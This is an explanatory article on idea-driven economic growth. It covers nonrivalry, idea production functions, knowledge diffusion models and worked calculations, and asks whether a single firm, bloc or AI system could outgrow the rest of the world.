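# Idea-driven economic growth: how far innovation depends on shared knowledge, and whether growth could concentrate in one agent

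## What an idea is in economics, and the claim in dispute

Idea-driven growth is growth in output per person that comes from better instructions for making and doing things, rather than from more workers, machines or land. It is central to modern explanations of the long rise in living standards. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, noted that an hour of work in the United States yielded ten times as much value as it had a century earlier, although the raw materials were the same. In the 1890s, for example, people could get a visual effect from iron oxide only by using it as a pigment. By 1990 they were coating plastic tape with it to record video.

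The older theory, set out by Robert Solow in 1956, treated such improvements as coming from outside the economy. Solow showed that as a country adds machines, each new one contributes less than the last, so machines alone cannot sustain growth. Romer made the search for ideas part of the theory, with people and firms looking for them because they expect to gain. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics, traces the whole approach to one property of ideas, that any number of people can use them at once.

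Some writers argue that if everyone's progress depends on everyone else's ideas, no single project, company or AI system could outgrow the rest of the world. Others think this does not follow. Much of the disagreement comes from a few terms that sound alike but mean different things.

### Ideas and objects

Jones defines an idea as a set of instructions for using existing things to produce more output or satisfaction. Calculus, the recipe for an antibiotic and Beethoven's Fifth Symphony are all ideas. Everything else is an object, including land, oil, machines and hours of a doctor's time. In a bakery, the recipe is an idea, while the flour, oven and baker are objects.

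Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up, unlike a loaf of bread. Jones uses Romer's example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once someone had found the right proportions, every parent could use them without preventing anyone else from doing so.

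Skills, unlike ideas, are rival. Romer observed that the ability to add is tied to a person's body, and that person cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas a second copy of a design costs almost nothing.

Whether people can all use an idea is separate from whether its owner lets them. A good is excludable if its owner can keep it from others by secrecy, law or technical means. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, gave everyday examples of each combination of rivalry and excludability. A car is rival and easy to keep from others. A parking space at a shopping centre is also rival, but hard to reserve. Copy-protected software is nonrival and excludable, and the findings of basic physics are nonrival and open to all. Drawing on newspaper reports of stolen trade secrets, he also described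 two former Du Pont employees who had demanded $10 million and threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra. Disclosure would not have stopped Du Pont from using its process, but the company could have lost the power to keep it from others.

Nonrivalry shows only that ideas can be shared. Patents can restrict the use of an idea, and people can forget it, as they did with Roman concrete. An argument about who will grow fastest therefore also needs a premise about excludability.

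### Why nonrivalry gives increasing returns

Suppose that a firm wants to double its output. It can build a second factory just like the first and hire the same number of workers again. It does not have to invent the product again, because the old design serves both factories. Romer worked this through for a maker of computer disk drives:

| Design work | Size of each drive | Factories and workers | Drives per year | Total storage |
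|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 20 megabytes | 1 factory, 100 workers | 100,000 | 2 million megabytes |
| 10,000 hours | 20 megabytes | 2 factories, 200 workers | 200,000 | 4 million megabytes |
| 20,000 hours | 30 megabytes | 2 factories, 200 workers | 200,000 | 6 million megabytes |

(Romer wrote "trillions of megabytes" where he meant trillions of bytes.) Doubling the factories and workers doubles output with the design unchanged. Doubling the design work as well triples output, even though the extra 10,000 hours of engineering improved the drive by only half. Increasing returns require only that a better idea is worth something, even if ideas do not come easily.

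In symbols, let A stand for the stock of ideas, X for all the objects in use, and F for the relation between these and output. For any multiple n greater than 1,

F(A, nX) = n F(A, X), and therefore F(nA, nX) > n F(A, X),

so long as more ideas raise output. The equality holds because a firm can replicate every object, and the inequality adds the gain from the ideas.

This is what frees growth from Solow's limit. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program could do the same for any number of them. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and nobody has to divide that stock by the number of people who use it. (How fast the stock itself rises is the business of the idea production function, an equation that links new ideas to the number of researchers and to the ideas already found.)

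If the disk-drive firm sold each drive at the cost of making one more, its revenue would just cover wages and the interest on the factory, leaving nothing to pay for the engineers' 10,000 hours. A firm that invents for profit must charge more than this cost, which it can do only if it keeps rivals from using the design for a while. Romer concluded that growth rests on ideas that are nonrival and *partly* excludable, with government-funded science as the obvious exception.

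The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy drawing on a shared stock of ideas and to a single firm with private designs, so it does not determine who benefits. A firm with fifty factories gains more from a secret improvement than a firm with one.

### How ideas travel, and how economists measure them

A knowledge spillover is a gain in productivity or invention that one party gets from another's research without paying its full value. For example, a café owner receives one by copying the online ordering system that a competitor spent a year getting to work. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, warned that researchers often confuse two kinds of gain. Banks and shops got the first kind when they became more productive by buying computers whose price had fallen far below what the improvement was worth to them. They did not need to learn how to design a computer. Griliches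 reserved the term "true spillover" for the second kind, in which one research team borrows ideas from another. His example was the makers of photographic equipment and of scientific instruments, who may buy little from each other but still learn a good deal from each other's work. Only this second kind of gain bears on whether an innovator needs other innovators.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, found that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the social gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001, about 2.2 per cent according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). This small share does not prove that innovators cannot hold on to their ideas, because most of the remaining gains went to consumers, who can pay less for a better product without learning how to make it. Profits eroded at an estimated 20 per cent a year,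 but expiring patents and the arrival of superior products contributed to this as well as imitation, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly competitors learned.

Knowledge diffusion is the passage of an idea from people who have it to people who do not, whether or not they pay for it. A sourdough method diffuses when an apprentice leaves to open her own shop, and also when the baker sells a course. Diffusion can occur without a spillover if a licensee pays the full value of the idea. The computer buyers gained from other people's research without learning the underlying design, which is a spillover without diffusion.

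Neither ideas nor their movement can be counted directly, and so economists lean on total factor productivity, the output that measured labour and capital do not account for. If a bakery turns out 5 per cent more loaves with the same staff, hours and ovens because someone has rearranged the order of work, its total factor productivity has risen by 5 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of its handbook of methods, sets out the calculation for the United States:

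growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour),

where the shares are the parts of the value of output that go to each. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output in private business outside farming rose 2.6 per cent and the combined inputs 1.7 per cent. Total factor productivity rose 0.8 per cent, the small discrepancy being due to rounding.

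Total factor productivity is a rough measure of ideas. *Total Factor Productivity*, a short history of the measure, repeats the old description of it as "a measure of our ignorance". It rises with better management, economies of scale, and the movement of people into jobs that suit them. Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* reports that Jones separates the stock of knowledge from a term for misallocation, and that one of his examples is falling discrimination against women and Black workers in higher-level jobs. The measure also leaves out some of the ideas that firms paid for, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts research and software as capital inputs. Its growth fell from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, but that does not mean Americans found half as many ideas. Averages over a decade or more are safer than figures for single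 years.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Innovation comes mainly from knowledge shared across people" is a sentence that many economists would accept without much thought. It can carry at least four claims:

1. Other people found most of the ideas that any one producer uses.
2. Finding new ideas requires continuing contact with others.
3. Most of the value of innovation lies in many small improvements, which people make in many places.
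4. Therefore no single agent can outgrow the rest, that is, grow faster than everyone else for long enough to become more capable than all of them together.

Producers clearly borrow most of what they know. A baker, for example, did not invent yeast, the oven or double-entry bookkeeping. But this shared knowledge is available to everybody, so it neither gives any producer a lead nor prevents one. In a hypothetical industry, every firm knows 1,000 ideas, and one firm found only ten of its ideas itself. This firm reads everything the others publish, keeps its own discoveries secret, and expands its stock of ideas by 10 per cent a year. The other firms share everything, and their common stock grows by 2 per cent a year. After seven years the secretive firm has about 1,950 ideas, and the others together have about 1,150. Other people still found 58 per cent of what the firm knows, so Claim 1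 remains true of it despite its large lead.

Claim 2 concerns need, whereas claim 1 concerned history, and writers on the subject often confuse the two. Innovators have drawn on one another, but this does not establish that a future innovator would have to. In a thought experiment of Romer's, two identical economies, cut off from each other, put the same effort into research and make the same discoveries in the same order. If one economy's designs could reach both, the other's engineers could stop work without any loss to the world. Isolation is plainly wasteful, since contact would let the second group work on different problems, but each isolated economy still makes discoveries. The example supports the modest claim that contact speeds up research, and it leaves open whether research would stall without it.

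Even if contact is necessary, it can be one-way, since a company can read every journal and publish nothing. The company may also find much of the contact it needs among its own staff. Claim 2 would therefore prevent the leader from outgrowing everyone else only if the leader depended on contributions that it could neither copy nor produce itself.

Claim 3, about small improvements, rules out one route to dominance, in which a small project makes a single great discovery and leaps ahead. It does not rule out a slower route, in which one organisation accumulates many small improvements. A chain with a thousand bakeries, for example, can try a thousand small changes, keep the successful ones in-house and introduce them in every bakery. Whether one organisation could cover enough places to do this for the whole economy depends on its size and reach, which claim 3 does not address.

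Claim 4 doesn't depend on the other three either. A hermit could make one enormous breakthrough without drawing on anyone else's work, then sell a product from which any buyer could learn how he did it. The first three claims would be false of him, but he would still have close competitors within a year.

### What "single agent" can mean

What claim 4 requires also depends on the size of the agent. A company that accounts for a thousandth of world output would have to grow about a thousandfold relative to the rest of the world, or ten doublings, to match the rest's combined output. A bloc of allied countries with 40 per cent of world output would have to grow by half relative to the rest. The second outcome would matter a great deal, but the theory of growth would have to explain a much smaller change.

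Size affects the other claims as well. A country or a bloc contains universities, suppliers and competing firms, so much of the sharing that economists describe takes place inside it. A company has fewer people to draw on but can more easily keep its discoveries to itself. An AI system together with its copies differs from both. A human researcher's skill is an object, in the sense given above, because it cannot leave the researcher's body. A trained AI system is software, which its owner can duplicate as cheaply as a design, although every running copy still occupies computers, which are as rival as an oven. Such an agent could add researchers without raising or training people. It is less clear whether the copies would differ enough to substitute for a varied population.

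There are three main views on whether claim 4 holds. The economist Robin Hanson and those who agree with him hold that innovation consists of so many small, widely spread pieces that no small project could come to exceed the rest of the world. A second group thinks that a sufficiently capable AI system, running in many copies, could do by itself the research that now takes a whole society. A third view is that the answer depends on how quickly followers copy the leader compared with how quickly the leader finds new ideas, so slower diffusion would make it easier for the leader to pull away.

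## Growth from a common stock of ideas

Most of the economists in this dispute work from one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ.

The left-hand side is the rate at which research adds new ideas to the stock of ideas, A. L is research labour, the number of people looking for ideas, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. Most of the disagreement is about the two exponents.

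The duplication exponent, λ, measures how adding researchers affects the flow of new ideas. If two drug companies race to develop the same compound, the loser's work adds nothing to the stock of ideas. Because of such duplication, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers would find only 41 per cent more ideas.

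The stock exponent, φ, reflects the net result of two opposite effects of existing ideas. Romer compared an engineer working today with one who had the same schooling a hundred years earlier. Today's engineer gets more done because she can use solutions found since then, which pushes φ above zero. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first, which pushes φ below zero.

A is measured here by total factor productivity, so a 1 per cent rise in A means a 1 per cent rise in productivity. All the estimates of φ below depend on this choice.

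### Romer's case: growth depends on the number of researchers

Romer set both exponents to 1. (He measured research labour by education and training rather than by counting heads.) Dividing both sides of the equation by A then gives

growth rate of A = θL.

If a million researchers produce growth of 2 per cent a year, two million produce 4 per cent. A constant number of researchers can sustain either rate indefinitely, because their productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas.

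Romer acknowledged how much depends on φ = 1. He described unbounded growth as closer to an assumption of the model than a result. He chose the value partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He thought that whether they would run out was an empirical question.

He also assumed that the stock is common to all researchers. In his example, an inventor patents a widget, and nobody else may make widgets without permission. Another inventor can still study the patent application and use what she learns to design a "wodget". The first inventor therefore controls the idea's use in production but not in research. Romer noted that one could make other assumptions about secrecy, so his model is not evidence that innovators share what they know.

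In this model, an economy with more researchers grows faster. If two identical economies had always been one, the combined economy would grow more than twice as fast as either would alone, because it would have twice as many skilled people and a larger fraction of them would work in research. Romer cited the historian Kenneth Sokoloff's finding that patenting in the early nineteenth-century United States rose sharply in counties that gained a canal or a dredged river. This fits the model, although canals brought customers as well as ideas, and the customers may also have encouraged patenting.

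### Jones's case: growth depends on how fast research labour grows

Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that models like Romer's did not fit the record of industrial economies. By then, the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. With φ = 1 and λ = 1, a fivefold increase should have raised growth from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, but no such rise occurred. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, put the growth of American income per person at 1.75 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 per cent from 1950 to 1994.

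Jones kept the equation and let φ be less than 1. Dividing by A now gives

growth rate of A = θ L^λ / A^(1−φ).

More researchers raise the top of this fraction, and a larger stock of ideas raises the bottom. The growth rate can stay constant only if the two rise at the same pace. If research labour grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If ideas grow at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

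g = λn / (1−φ).

The economy tends towards this rate. When ideas grow faster than g, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, so growth slows; it speeds up when ideas grow more slowly than g. For example, with λ = 1, φ = −2 and research labour growing by 3 per cent a year, ideas grow by 1 per cent a year in the long run.

Neither θ nor L appears in the formula. Doubling the number of researchers, or making each of them twice as good, permanently raises the stock of ideas above what it would have been, but raises the growth rate only temporarily. Since the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100 per cent, research labour ultimately grows only as fast as the population. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and more than 80 per cent to rising education,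 better use of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue indefinitely.

Jones thinks better researchers are unlikely to take the place of more researchers. If every year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, a research staff might do the work of one twice its size, but this gain happens only once. For education to sustain exponential growth, people whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for this.

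Alwyn Young proposed a different solution in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. In his account, a larger market supports more kinds of product, and the additional researchers spread out over them. The number working on each product need not rise, so growth need not rise either. A small group working on its own might therefore maintain its pace of improvement by concentrating on fewer products, though it would have less variety.

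### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The size of φ is an empirical matter. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending adjusted for researchers' wages. This ratio would be constant if φ were 1, but they found that it was falling sharply in almost every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

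Moore's law is a well-known case of steady growth that has required more and more research. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to growth of 35 per cent a year. To sustain that rate for decades, chip companies increased the number of researchers 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In farming, yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

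Rearranging the formula for long-run growth turns such figures into a value for φ:

1−φ = λn / g.

For Moore's law, research labour grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent, so 1−φ is about 0.2 if λ = 1. Jones puts 1−φ at about 3 for the whole economy, which makes φ about −2. For corn and soybeans, 1−φ is around 6 or 7.

These numbers are easier to compare as the number of researchers needed to keep up the same percentage growth after a doubling. Once chip density has doubled, it takes about 15 per cent more researchers. Once the productivity of the whole economy has doubled, it takes eight times as many, and for corn the factor is 64 or more. So φ varies widely between fields, and a single figure for the economy hides this.

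Critics argue that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find. Their case, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2025, relies mainly on *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a working paper from the same year by Teresa Fort and colleagues. A productivity measure counts an idea only once people use it. If plant breeders kept inventing better seeds but farmers stopped buying them, yields would stagnate, and an economist might wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

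Fort and colleagues therefore counted patents, using census records of American firms. They estimated that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 per cent since 1977, but the ratio varies so much that they could not be confident of any rise. They could rule out a fall as large as Bloom and colleagues' account implies. The number of breakthrough patents, those whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research, but the stock-market value of the average patent fell. They conclude that firms invent as well as ever and that markets have become worse at rewarding the firms that do. They cite other research, which found that less productive American firms gained market share and that laggards caught up with leaders less often.

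The critics have a good point about the economy as a whole, where slow productivity growth has many possible causes. Their point is weaker for chips, because the extra transistors did reach the market every year, and companies still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep the doubling going. Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas, since firms can change how readily they file them.

Even if patents do measure ideas, a constant number per dollar implies Romer's φ = 1 only if every patent raises productivity by the same percentage. If every patent instead adds the same absolute amount, φ = 0, and steady growth still requires ever more researchers. Nobody has settled which case is closer to the truth, so it is safest to work with a range of values for φ.

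### A group that stops exchanging ideas

The two models can show what a group of researchers would lose by working alone. The calculations below are an original illustration, not taken from Romer or Jones. Suppose a group has a constant share s of the world's researchers. Its researchers are as able as the rest, and it starts with the same stock of ideas as everyone else. Then all exchange between the group and the rest of the world stops.

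The group's growth rate immediately falls to s^λ times its previous value. If the group has 1 per cent of the world's researchers and λ = 1, the rate falls to one hundredth of what it was. Later growth depends on φ.

If φ = 1, the group's growth stays at 1 per cent of the pooled rate for ever, and the group falls behind without limit. In Romer's full model, where people choose between research and production, a group with too little skilled labour fares even worse because it does no research.

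If φ is below 1, the group recovers its growth rate. It has fewer ideas than the rest of the world would have had with it, so it has not yet used up the easier discoveries. In the long run its stock grows as fast as the pooled stock, at a lower level:

group's stock / pooled stock = s^(λ/(1−φ)).

With φ = −2 and λ = 1, this is the cube root of 0.01, or about 22 per cent. Losing 1 per cent of researchers would lower the outside world's stock by only about 0.3 per cent in the long run.

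This result does not depend on the exact value of λ. The data on research effort and growth determine only the ratio of λ to 1−φ. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply φ = −0.5, and the group would still settle at 22 per cent.

The recovery is very slow, however. Jones gives a formula for the time that a growth rate takes to return halfway to its long-run value:

years = ln((g₀ + g) / g₀) / ((1−φ) g),

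where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If pooled ideas grow by 1 per cent a year, the isolated group begins at 0.01 per cent and needs about 154 years to get halfway back. After a century its stock is at 39 per cent of the pooled level and still falling relative to it. A group with half of the world's researchers has a much easier time. It needs about 37 years and ends up at 79 per cent.

The result also depends on the field. Based on the figures for Moore's law, 1 per cent of the world's chip researchers would make almost no progress in the ten years after the break, while the pooled researchers would increase chip density more than thirtyfold.

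Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer examined the opposite change, two separate economies coming together, in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991). In the version of their model that uses Romer's equation, trade in goods between two equal economies leaves long-run growth unchanged, but letting researchers in each economy use the other's ideas raises it permanently. If the economies are even slightly unequal, trade in goods without any exchange of ideas tends to end with one economy doing all the research and the other specialising in manufactures. In a second version, where research depends on purchased equipment, trade in goods is enough to raise long-run growth.

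The permanent rise in growth depends on the assumption that φ = 1. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, two equal groups that pool their ideas eventually have 26 per cent more than each would have had alone, but they grow at the same rate as before. Under either assumption, isolation harms a group, especially a small one, and gives it no way to outgrow the rest.

### A group that reads everything and publishes nothing

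Secrecy need not mean isolation. Suppose instead that the group learns every outside idea at once and keeps all its own discoveries to itself. Let B be the public stock and let q be the group's private ideas as a fraction of B. The group then works with a stock of B(1+q), so q is its lead over everyone else. Outsiders and the group add to their ideas as follows:

new public ideas = θ ((1−s)L)^λ B^φ

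new private ideas = θ (sL)^λ (B(1+q))^φ.

The lead is stable when public and private ideas grow at the same percentage rate. Dividing the first line by B and the second by qB, and setting the results equal, gives

q (1+q)^(−φ) = (s/(1−s))^λ.

The table sets the lead beside the result of complete isolation for two sizes of group, with λ = 1.

| φ | Isolated, 1% of researchers | Isolated, 50% | Lead from one-way reading, 1% | Lead from one-way reading, 50% |
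|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 22% of pooled level | 79% of pooled level | 1% | 47% |
| 0 | 1% of pooled level | 50% of pooled level | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% of pooled growth rate | 50% of pooled growth rate | 1% | grows without limit |

A small group does much better by reading everyone's work while hiding its own than by isolating itself. Whichever value of φ is right, it gains a small lead instead of suffering a ruinous loss. But that approach alone does not let the group outgrow the world, because the lead settles at about the group's share of researchers, and after that the group grows no faster than anyone else.

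Having more talented researchers does not change this result much. Multiplying the productivity of the group's researchers by a hundred has the same effect in the equation as multiplying s/(1−s) by a hundred. With φ = −2, a group with 1 per cent of the world's researchers would then lead by 47 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That lead would be an enormous commercial advantage, but it would stay fixed. A group with 90 per cent of all researchers would lead by about 147 per cent.

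When φ is below 1, the group can keep widening its lead only if its research labour keeps growing faster than the rest of the world's. In the earlier example, the secretive firm's stock of ideas grew by 10 per cent a year and its competitors' by 2 per cent. At φ = −2 and λ = 1, sustaining those rates would eventually require the firm's research labour to grow by 30 per cent a year and its competitors' by 6 per cent. No ordinary company can hire that fast for long, but an agent whose research labour grew with its stock of ideas might escape this limit.

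Romer's φ = 1 is more favourable to concentration, but only for a large group. With λ = 1, the lead of a group with a share s of researchers settles at s/(1−2s). This is 200 per cent for a group with 40 per cent of researchers, and the lead grows without limit once the group has half. A bloc of countries might reach that threshold, but a small project would first have to grow large by some other means.

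The value of λ matters here, though it did not under isolation. If λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.5, the group with 1 per cent of researchers gains a lead of about 10 per cent, because a small team wastes less effort duplicating its own work. This assumes that the group never duplicates the work of outsiders.

These leads are probably all too high, because the calculation assumes that outsiders never make the group's private discoveries themselves. That assumption fits poorly with a negative φ. If ideas become harder to find because people take the easy ones first, outsiders will make many of the same discoveries independently. In the extreme case, where everyone finds the same ideas in the same order, a group with half of the researchers or fewer has no lasting lead.

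### Instant and free diffusion

Both models assume a single stock of ideas that every researcher can use in full and for free as soon as they are discovered. This is a reasonable simplification for the whole world over many decades. Jones warns against applying his equation to individual countries, because nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through the ideas of its own researchers.

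It is a poor description of any particular decade. In their 2015 review *Globalization and Growth*, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman conclude from earlier studies that knowledge spillovers between countries are substantial but far from complete. Isolated groups and groups that read everything are therefore both extreme cases. Real followers get some of the leader's ideas late and others never, and a real leader gets everyone else's ideas in the same way. Leaks from the leader would reduce the leads in the table, while delays in reading outside work would move a secretive group part of the way towards isolation.

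The assumption also leaves out the time learning takes. A published design is free to copy, but an engineer may need months to understand it, and she cannot spend those months inventing. Because A is only a quantity, the equation does not represent who knows which ideas or whom they learned them from. In other growth models, learning takes time and depends on whom one meets.

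## Growth from learning from one another

Some economists model growth without a common stock of ideas, because useful knowledge often stays with the people who have it. A builder may use a better way of laying bricks for years before anyone in the next town sees it. In these models, each person has their own knowledge and improves by meeting someone who knows more. *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014) develops one of the most prominent models of this kind.

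### Producing or searching

In Lucas and Moll's model, each person has a productivity level z, the amount they could produce in a year of full-time work. Each person spends a fraction s of their time searching for better methods and the rest producing, so their annual output is (1 − s)z. Searchers meet other people at random, at a rate of α(s) per year. More searching brings more meetings, but each extra hour adds fewer than the last.

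If the other person is more productive, the searcher adopts that person's method at once, and otherwise carries on as before. The other person gains nothing from the meeting and may not notice it.

Nobody in this economy needs a patent, unlike the inventing firms in Romer's model. People look for better methods even under perfect competition, because finding a method takes time and luck even when anyone may copy it. Lucas and Moll describe such knowledge as rival in the short run and nonrival in the long run.

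People who divide their time between the two activities search up to the point where

z = α′(s) × ∫ [V(y) − V(z)] f(y) dy,

with the integral running over all productivity levels y above z. The left-hand side is the output lost by searching a little more. On the right, α′(s) is the extra chance of a meeting, V is the value of a person's future earnings, and f(y) is the density of people at level y. Very productive people give up more output when they search, and there are fewer people from whom they could learn. In Lucas and Moll's calculations, the least productive therefore search all the time and the most productive hardly search at all.

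### How meetings turn into growth

The arithmetic is simplest if everyone meets others at the same fixed rate α, however they spend their time. Let S be the share of people whose productivity is above some level z. This share rises only when a person below z meets a person above it. A fraction 1 − S of the population is below z, each of them has α meetings a year, and the other person is above z with probability S. So

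dS/dt = αS(1 − S).

The same equation describes the spread of an infection. While S is small, 1 − S is close to 1, so the share grows at a rate of about α.

How much productivity rises as a result depends on how far ahead the most productive people are. Lucas and Moll assume a Pareto tail, which means that at high levels the share above z falls as a power of z:

S ≈ k z^(−1/θ).

Here k is a constant and θ measures how spread out the top of the distribution is. (It has nothing to do with the θ in the idea production function.) With θ = 0.5, twice as high a level of productivity has a quarter as many people above it. After t years of meetings, the share above z is about k e^(αt) z^(−1/θ). The level that a fixed share of people exceed must therefore rise at the rate

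growth rate = αθ.

For example, if people have one meeting every 25 years on average, α is 0.04. With θ = 0.5, growth is then 2 per cent a year. If one person in 1,000 can now make more than 100 units a year and one in 4,000 can make more than 200, then about 35 years later one in 1,000 can make more than 200. In the full model, where people choose how much to search, α is the average of their meeting rates.

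Lucas and Moll took θ = 0.5 from the spread of American earnings, then chose the meeting rate that would give 2 per cent growth, roughly the growth of income per person in rich countries since the Second World War. Because they chose the rate to produce this figure, the figure is not evidence for the model. Economists who apply such models to firms usually put θ near 1, which would require only about half as many meetings for the same growth.

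The model also assumes that a beginner can take over an expert's method as easily as one slightly better than their own. Lucas and Moll drop this assumption in a second version, where the chance of successful copying falls as the gap between two people widens, but never below δ. Growth is then αθδ. If people could copy those far ahead of them in only one meeting out of four, growth would fall to a quarter of its previous rate, and further once people responded by searching less.

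### Why people search too little

When someone learns a better method, the people they meet can learn it from them. The learner earns nothing from this benefit to others and so ignores it when deciding how long to search. Lucas and Moll compared the outcome with what a hypothetical planner would choose if they controlled everyone's time and maximized total output, with future output discounted. The planner makes everyone search more, except those who already search full-time, and the economy grows faster.

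A government could get the same result by using a flat income tax to subsidize search. More productive people give up more income for each hour they spend searching, so the subsidy rate would have to rise with earnings, and the scheme would be regressive. Lucas and Moll ignore all other purposes of taxation here.

Growth can slow when people learn more from each meeting. In another version of the model, people can also learn when someone else seeks them out. They then have less reason to seek out others, and growth falls as this passive learning becomes easier. The planner would instead send the most productive people out to teach full-time.

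In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth*, Perla and Tonetti (2014) studied firms that either produce or pay a cost to search for a better technology among those in use. Firms below a certain productivity search, and the rest produce. As the searching firms catch up, firms that were in the middle end up near the bottom, so searching becomes worthwhile for them too. This sustains growth, which is faster when the productivity distribution has a thicker upper tail. The model's assumptions are simple enough to yield explicit formulas.

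Perla, Tonetti and Waugh (2021) later applied the idea to trade in *Equilibrium Technology Diffusion, Trade, and Growth*. In their model, opening a country to trade raises the profits of its best firms relative to its worst, so the worst firms have more to gain from adopting a better technology and put more effort into finding one. Growth rises even though firms copy only others in their own country. By contrast, trade in goods alone did not raise growth in the first version of Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model.

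### The best agent learns nothing

If nobody is above some level z, then S = 0 there, so the equation gives dS/dt = 0 and S stays at zero. Meetings therefore cannot take anyone past the best method already in use, and the person who has that method gains nothing from them.

Every finite population has a most productive member, so growth by imitation alone has to end. *Four Models of Knowledge Diffusion and Growth* (Luttmer 2015) makes this point about its own models and about Lucas and Moll's. But the growth may last a long time. In a population of a million people with α = 0.04, a method that only one person knows takes roughly 350 years to reach half of the others. Typical productivity could rise for most of that time while the most productive member's stayed the same. A long record of growth therefore doesn't show that the most productive member was also improving.

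Lucas and Moll avoid the problem by assuming an unlimited population with a Pareto tail, so there is always someone more productive to learn from. They acknowledge that, taken literally, this assumption means all knowledge existed at the start. The tail also has to be thick. If productivity followed a bell curve, as height does, the most productive people would thin out too quickly and the growth rate would fall towards zero.

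Luttmer (2020), in *Bounded Learning from Incumbent Firms*, notes that models in which growth comes from people learning from one another can produce any growth rate, however high, given the right starting distribution. He traces this to the assumption that people can learn from anyone, no matter how far ahead. When he limits how much a new firm can learn from an existing one, and then raises that limit without bound, the economy settles on the slowest of the growth rates that were possible without a limit.

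The claim that a leader has nothing to learn also depends on treating knowledge as a single number. The best bakery in a city may keep poor accounts and could learn bookkeeping from a worse bakery. Only an agent that is ahead in everything would have nothing to learn from others, and the company with the highest overall productivity is rarely ahead in everything. Real leaders therefore probably learn more from those behind them than these models allow.

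### Where new methods come from

Lucas and Moll added a source of new ideas in a later part of their paper. People still meet one another, but they also occasionally draw undiscovered ideas from an outside stock. If this stock has a Pareto tail thicker than that of existing productivity, growth is α times the tail parameter of the stock. This rate does not depend on how often discoveries occur, so they can be extremely rare. Without meetings, however, long-run growth is zero. Lucas and Moll conclude that "diffusion rather than innovation is the engine for growth".

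This conclusion depends on how discovery works in their model. An inventor's past discoveries do not improve the next idea. Someone who draws one idea a year has drawn 100 after a century and 200 after two. With θ = 0.5, doubling the number of draws raises the best of them by about 41 per cent, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Meetings overcome this slowdown because the people one meets have met others, who had met others in turn. Luttmer shows that the number of separate draws behind each person's method grows exponentially. Anything else that made the number of draws grow exponentially would have the same effect.

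Samuel Kortum had already used growth in research for this purpose. In his *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), as Luttmer describes it, researchers draw from a fixed distribution with a power-law tail, and the number of draws has to grow exponentially. If it grows at rate n, productivity grows at rate θn. Draws that increase by 4 per cent a year give growth of 2 per cent when θ = 0.5, the same as in the example with meetings. People share the results of research in this account, but earlier discoveries do not improve later draws. (In the terms of the idea production function, φ = 1 − 1/θ, so that θ = 1/3 gives Jones's value of −2.)

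Luttmer's own models need neither an initial productivity distribution with a thick tail nor a growing population. Each producer's log productivity drifts upwards at an average rate μ and also moves up and down by chance, with σ measuring the size of the chance movements. (A change of 0.1 in log productivity is about 10 per cent.) From time to time producers meet, and those who have been unlucky copy those who have been lucky, which replaces the effects of bad luck with those of good luck.

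The simplest case has only two producers. With μ = 0, each would get nowhere on average alone. If each finds the other at rate α, and both keep the better of their two methods whenever they meet, total gains divided by total time come to

½ σ √(2α).

In a large population whose members all start within some finite range of productivity, the growth rate is

μ + σ √(2α).

Suppose chance moves a producer's productivity by about 10 per cent in a typical year, and each producer looks at someone else's method once every 50 years. Learning from others then adds 2 percentage points to annual growth in a large population, and 1 point in a population of only two producers. This contribution rises with the square root of how often producers look at each other's methods, so they must look four times as often to double it.

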